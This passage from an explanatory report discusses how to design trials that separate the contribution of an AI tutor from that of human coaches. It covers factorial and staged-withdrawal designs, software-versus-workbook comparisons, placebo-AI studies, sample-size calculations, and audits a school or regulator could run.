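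A main effect can also be the wrong measure. The education authority's software added 2 points without staff and 10 with them, so its main effect was 6, an average that no school would have experienced. A school that already has staff needs to know the 10-point effect. In a four-group trial, estimating that effect uses only half the people and has a variance of 8/*N*, so detecting 0.10 SD takes about 6,300 people. A trial with only the two groups with staff would need 3,100.

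### Adding the AI, or thinning out the staff

The two-group version gives the AI to a random half of the staff, as the Tutor CoPilot trial did. It suits an organisation that plans to keep its staff, but it can't show how the AI would perform without them.

Comparing test scores can also miss one of the AI's main benefits. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that, after the LearnLM trial, 82.4% of the tutors said the AI's most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. This benefit won't appear in the test scores if both groups in a trial have the same number of pupils per tutor. A trial could instead give each tutor with the AI twice as many pupils and check whether scores hold up.

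A company that wants to employ fewer people can test what they contribute by cutting their hours at different sites in random order. Suppose it has coaches in 24 schools and wants to halve their hours. It could randomly assign eight schools to make the cut in January, eight in March and eight in May. In February, it can compare the eight schools that have made the cut with the 16 still waiting. Approaching exams or better-rested pupils would affect both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them.

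Experiments can also vary the amount of support by degrees. *Determining the Right Levels of Health Coaching and Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback* describes preparations for a trial to test the dose of coaching. A trial of an AI tutor could compare groups with one coach for every 5, 10 or 20 pupils.

The main weakness of withdrawal is that the staff's influence remains after they leave. Pupils who have had a coach since September may keep their habits, so the results could look better than in a school that never had one. The remaining coaches may also work unusually hard for a few months. Where mistakes can injure people, someone must still watch and be able to step in. The researchers should count near misses in these services, because waiting for enough injuries to compare would be unacceptable.

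### Same staff, same minutes, simpler software

Another way to find out what the technology adds is to replace it with something simpler and keep everything else the same. Ma and colleagues did this in rural China with 4,024 boarding pupils in 352 primary-school classes. They randomly assigned classes to weekly mathematics sessions on a computer, weekly sessions with a pencil and a workbook, or no extra sessions.

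Both kinds of session covered the same material for 40 minutes every Sunday afternoon. The same organisation ran them, and the adults in the room had the same training and were told not to teach. The software had games, virtual coins and immediate feedback, while the workbook had answers to the odd-numbered exercises at the back.

At the end of the year, pupils who had used the software scored no better on a mathematics test than pupils who had used workbooks or had no extra sessions, so the test showed no gain to divide between the software and the extra practice. The software sessions did raise teachers' grades compared with no sessions, but not clearly compared with workbooks, so most of that gain probably came from the extra practice. Pupils who used the software liked their mathematics class more.

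Earlier trials compared two weekly sessions of this kind of software with no sessions and found gains of 0.12 to 0.18 SD, which readers could easily have credited to the technology. Ma and colleagues also mention an English trial in which teaching assistants taught reading to groups of three or four children using either computers or paper. Both methods worked, and paper did slightly better.

The result of a trial that replaces the AI with something else depends heavily on the replacement. An AI tutor will show a large benefit over a dull worksheet and perhaps none over well-written solutions. The fairest replacement is probably the same exercises with written hints and no chat, because a school could realistically buy that instead. Even then, the trial measures only what the AI adds over that particular alternative.

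### Scoring drafts that nobody sees

A service that can't risk letting its AI answer the public can still test it by storing its replies instead of sending them. Each time a pupil sends a message, the AI drafts a reply, and a tutor who hasn't seen the draft answers as usual. Experienced teachers later score both replies without knowing who wrote which. Unlike in the LearnLM trial, the draft can't influence the tutor's reply.

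But the drafts show only what the AI would have said next in a conversation that a person had guided up to that point. If the AI had answered the first message, the pupil might have replied differently or left.

Expert scores are also an unreliable guide to how much people learn. In a second study, Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI models from StudentBench, in 2,028 paired reviews. Some models that did poorly in these reviews still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed, which a teacher scoring stored drafts would not notice, helps to explain this. Typical reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for the fastest model to 31 for the slowest, and students sent more messages to the faster ones.

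Students disputed fewer mathematics answers from the models whose practice problems the experts preferred, so the experts' preferences did reflect a real difference between the models. Scoring drafts is therefore a reasonable way to look for mistakes before release, but it can't replace a test of what students have learned.

### What psychotherapists found when they removed one part

For decades, researchers have run experiments to find out which parts of a psychotherapy help. In a "dismantling" study, some patients get the full treatment and others get it with one part missing. In an "additive" study, some patients get an extra part.

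*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a famous study by Jacobson and colleagues. Patients with depression received either a full course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a version without work on their deeper beliefs, or only the part that encourages people to become more active. The three groups of 50 patients did about equally well, and some observers concluded that the activity part was enough by itself.

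Yet every patient had the activity part, so the trial couldn't measure its effect or show whether work on negative thoughts alone would have helped. Similarly, a school that removes its AI but keeps its coaches won't learn whether the AI could help pupils without a coach.

Most of these studies were also far too small. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) pooled 66 of them, with an average of 23 people per group. It estimated that detecting a plausible effect of 0.24 SD would take over 250 people per group, while groups of 23 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 SD. So if a vendor drops its coaches for 23 pupils and reports "no significant difference", that is almost no evidence that the coaches don't matter.

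Across the pooled studies, removing a part made no significant difference, but adding one improved the targeted symptoms by 0.14 SD at the end of treatment and 0.28 SD at follow-up. One possible reason is that researchers usually add a part they believe in and often remove one they don't. Ten of the studies removed parts of a trauma therapy that uses eye movements, and many of these seemed designed to debunk the eye movements. Beliefs about AI might similarly lead an AI company to test adding it and a sceptical teachers' union to test removing it.

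Bell and colleagues also pass on a warning that patients tend to improve most in the first weeks, so whichever part of a treatment comes first looks the most effective. If an AI tutoring service starts with a month of intensive coaching and then leaves pupils to the software, the coaches may get credit for gains that would have come early anyway.

The multiphase optimisation strategy tests the components of an intervention before testing the whole package. *Optimizing a Behavioral Sleep Intervention for Gynecologic Cancer Survivors* credits it to Collins and colleagues. Developers choose and pilot possible components, run an experiment that switches each one on or off at random, and then test the chosen package in an ordinary trial. *Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* calls the components "candidate" components because developers may drop any that perform badly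 or cost too much. According to Watkins and Newbold, a treatment for quitting smoking assembled this way outperformed the recommended standard care.

Watkins and Newbold's own trial, IMPROVE-2, shows how the middle stage can test many components efficiently. It tests seven components of an online therapy with 767 adults. For each component, half of the adults get it and half don't, so every estimate uses data from all 767. The trial uses only 32 of the 128 possible combinations, which requires assuming that effects that depend on three or more components at once are negligible.

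An AI tutoring company could test its coaches, chat window, prizes and choice of exercises together in this way. About 3,100 pupils would be enough to detect a main effect of 0.10 SD for each of the four. Testing whether the chat window works better with coaches would still take 12,500 pupils, because that is an interaction.

### When people know they have AI

Even a well-designed comparison can go wrong if the word "AI" changes how people behave. Researchers have tested this with sham AI, which participants believe is helping them but which does nothing.

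In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles, for instance by watching their faces through a webcam. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, belief in the AI raised expectations. In the smaller one, people also rated their performance more highly afterwards, although their error rate didn't clearly change.

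In a letter-recognition task, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found that people expected to do well with a sham AI even after hearing that it would make them worse. They also performed slightly better with it. But in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse that was supposedly AI-assisted, and staged a small set-up error to make the story convincing. The students expected to do better, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse didn't clearly change.

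An evaluation that relies on users' opinions is therefore at more risk than one that uses a test. However, all of these tasks were short, and a belief that makes little difference in an hour on a computer task might matter more over a school year. Pupils might try harder to avoid disappointing a person, or ask a machine more questions because they don't worry about disappointing it.

A study of tutoring gives some support to both possibilities. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two sessions by text chat, presenting one tutor as human and the other as an AI. The same person wrote the tutor's messages in both. Students rated their relationship with the "human" higher (a median of 19 out of 24, against 16), but none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In interviews, some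 said a human presence motivated them and others said it made them anxious. Several wrote more casually to the "human". The study didn't measure learning.

Staff have expectations too. After ten students, the tutor in that study worried about treating the two conditions differently, and from then on didn't know which label each student had seen. A coach who believes the AI is teaching well may explain less mathematics, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

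Researchers can hide which condition participants are in, called "blinding", when two versions of a service look alike, such as two chatbots or a chatbot and a person typing, but not when the difference is whether a coach is in the room. A fake AI tutor is also hard to build, because a chatbot that gives believable replies will probably teach something. Watkins and Newbold describe the same problem with placebo therapies, which tend to become real therapies once they are convincing.

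Vu and colleagues misled their students for about an hour and a half, then explained the deception and offered to delete their data, which nobody requested. That seems acceptable for a short study of adults, but not for a year of a child's schooling or for someone in distress, who may decide what to reveal depending on who is reading. In a longer trial, researchers can tell everyone beforehand that they may get any of several versions and will learn which one at the end. The people who mark the final test and analyse the results can nearly always work blind without deceiving anyone. It is also easy to ask pupils and staff at the start how much they expect the service to help.

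### A full test of an AI tutor with coaches

Suppose a company sells an AI mathematics tutor together with human coaches and says that the product "raises scores". Researchers first need to turn this into testable claims. In their trial, every class gets the same exercises and a supervisor who keeps order. They randomly assign each class to get the AI, a coach, both or neither. Classes without the AI get written hints and solutions instead.

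| Claim | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI adds at least 0.10 SD to coaching | Coach and AI, against coach and written hints | Plausible range entirely below 0.10 |
| The AI adds at least 0.10 SD without coaches | AI alone, against written hints alone | Plausible range entirely below 0.10 |
| Schools can drop the coaches and lose at most 0.05 SD | Coach and AI, against AI alone | Plausible range for the loss entirely above 0.05 |

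If the AI and coaches are assigned to whole classes of 25 and pupils take a test at the start of the year, each comparison needs about 12,800 pupils in some 510 classes to detect a difference of 0.10 SD. The plausible range would then extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. An estimated benefit of 0.02 SD would refute either of the company's first two claims, but an estimate of 0.05 SD would not. Confirming that schools can safely drop the coaches would take about four times as many pupils, even if the coaches made no difference, because the trial would have to rule out a loss of more than 0.05 SD.

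All classes should have the same timetable, such as three 40-minute sessions a week. If pupils with the AI choose to practise more at home, that is a real benefit, but the company should report those minutes separately so nobody mistakes extra practice for better explanations. Each coach should work either with the AI or without it, since tutors in the LearnLM trial said they picked up ideas from its drafts.

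Pupils should take the final test without AI. It should be a standard test that the company didn't write, on material that every class has covered. Repeating it a few months later would show how much pupils had retained. Independent evaluators should hold the data, because developers' own studies tend to report larger effects.

Before the first session, the evaluators should publish their main outcome, their comparisons and a rule that the analysis will include every pupil in the draw. Ma and colleagues named the mathematics test as their main outcome in advance. Their software sessions had no clear effect on scores across all pupils, but raised boys' scores by 0.10 SD compared with no sessions. Without a published plan, a vendor could have reported only the boys' gain.

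The coaches should also log the minutes they spend encouraging pupils, fixing computers, explaining mathematics and correcting the AI. The log must include time spent by the company's own staff, whether they visit or work remotely. If coaches with the AI spend much less time explaining than those without it, equal test scores could mean that the AI has taken over some of their teaching. If they spend more time explaining, part of any gain in scores may come from the coaches.

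### What a single school or a regulator could do

A school with 100 pupils can test what the AI adds to the coaches' work by switching the AI on and off. Suppose the year has 20 topics and the coaches stay throughout. For each pupil, the school randomly picks ten topics on which the chat window works. On the other ten, the window shows written hints instead. A week after each topic, the pupil takes a short quiz without help.

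This design is far more efficient because each pupil is compared with themselves. If quiz scores vary around a pupil's own average by 0.8 SD, the difference between the 1,000 scores with the AI and the 1,000 without it has a variance of 0.64/1,000 + 0.64/1,000, so its standard error is about 0.036. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, the same effect that a two-group trial with 3,100 pupils could detect.

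The result would apply to that school, with its coaches, on quizzes taken after a week. Habits pupils learn from the AI, such as checking each step, could also carry over to the next topic, which would make the AI look less useful. But a head teacher deciding whether to renew a licence could get an answer within a year, and the extra work would be writing and marking 20 quizzes.

A regulator can ask for records instead of running classes. It could require the company to hand over the AI's first drafts, the staff's changes and the time staff spent for 300 ordinary sessions chosen at random. Independent teachers would then score the drafts. If they found no serious errors in any session, the rule of three would put the share of sessions with such errors below about 1%, but only for conversations that staff had helped to steer.

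The regulator could also require companies to cut staff in random order. A company that has already decided to halve its coaches' hours can draw lots to choose which schools lose hours first, which takes almost no extra effort. If it cuts hours everywhere on the same day, it will have no schools with full coaching left for comparison and can't tell what the coaches were doing.
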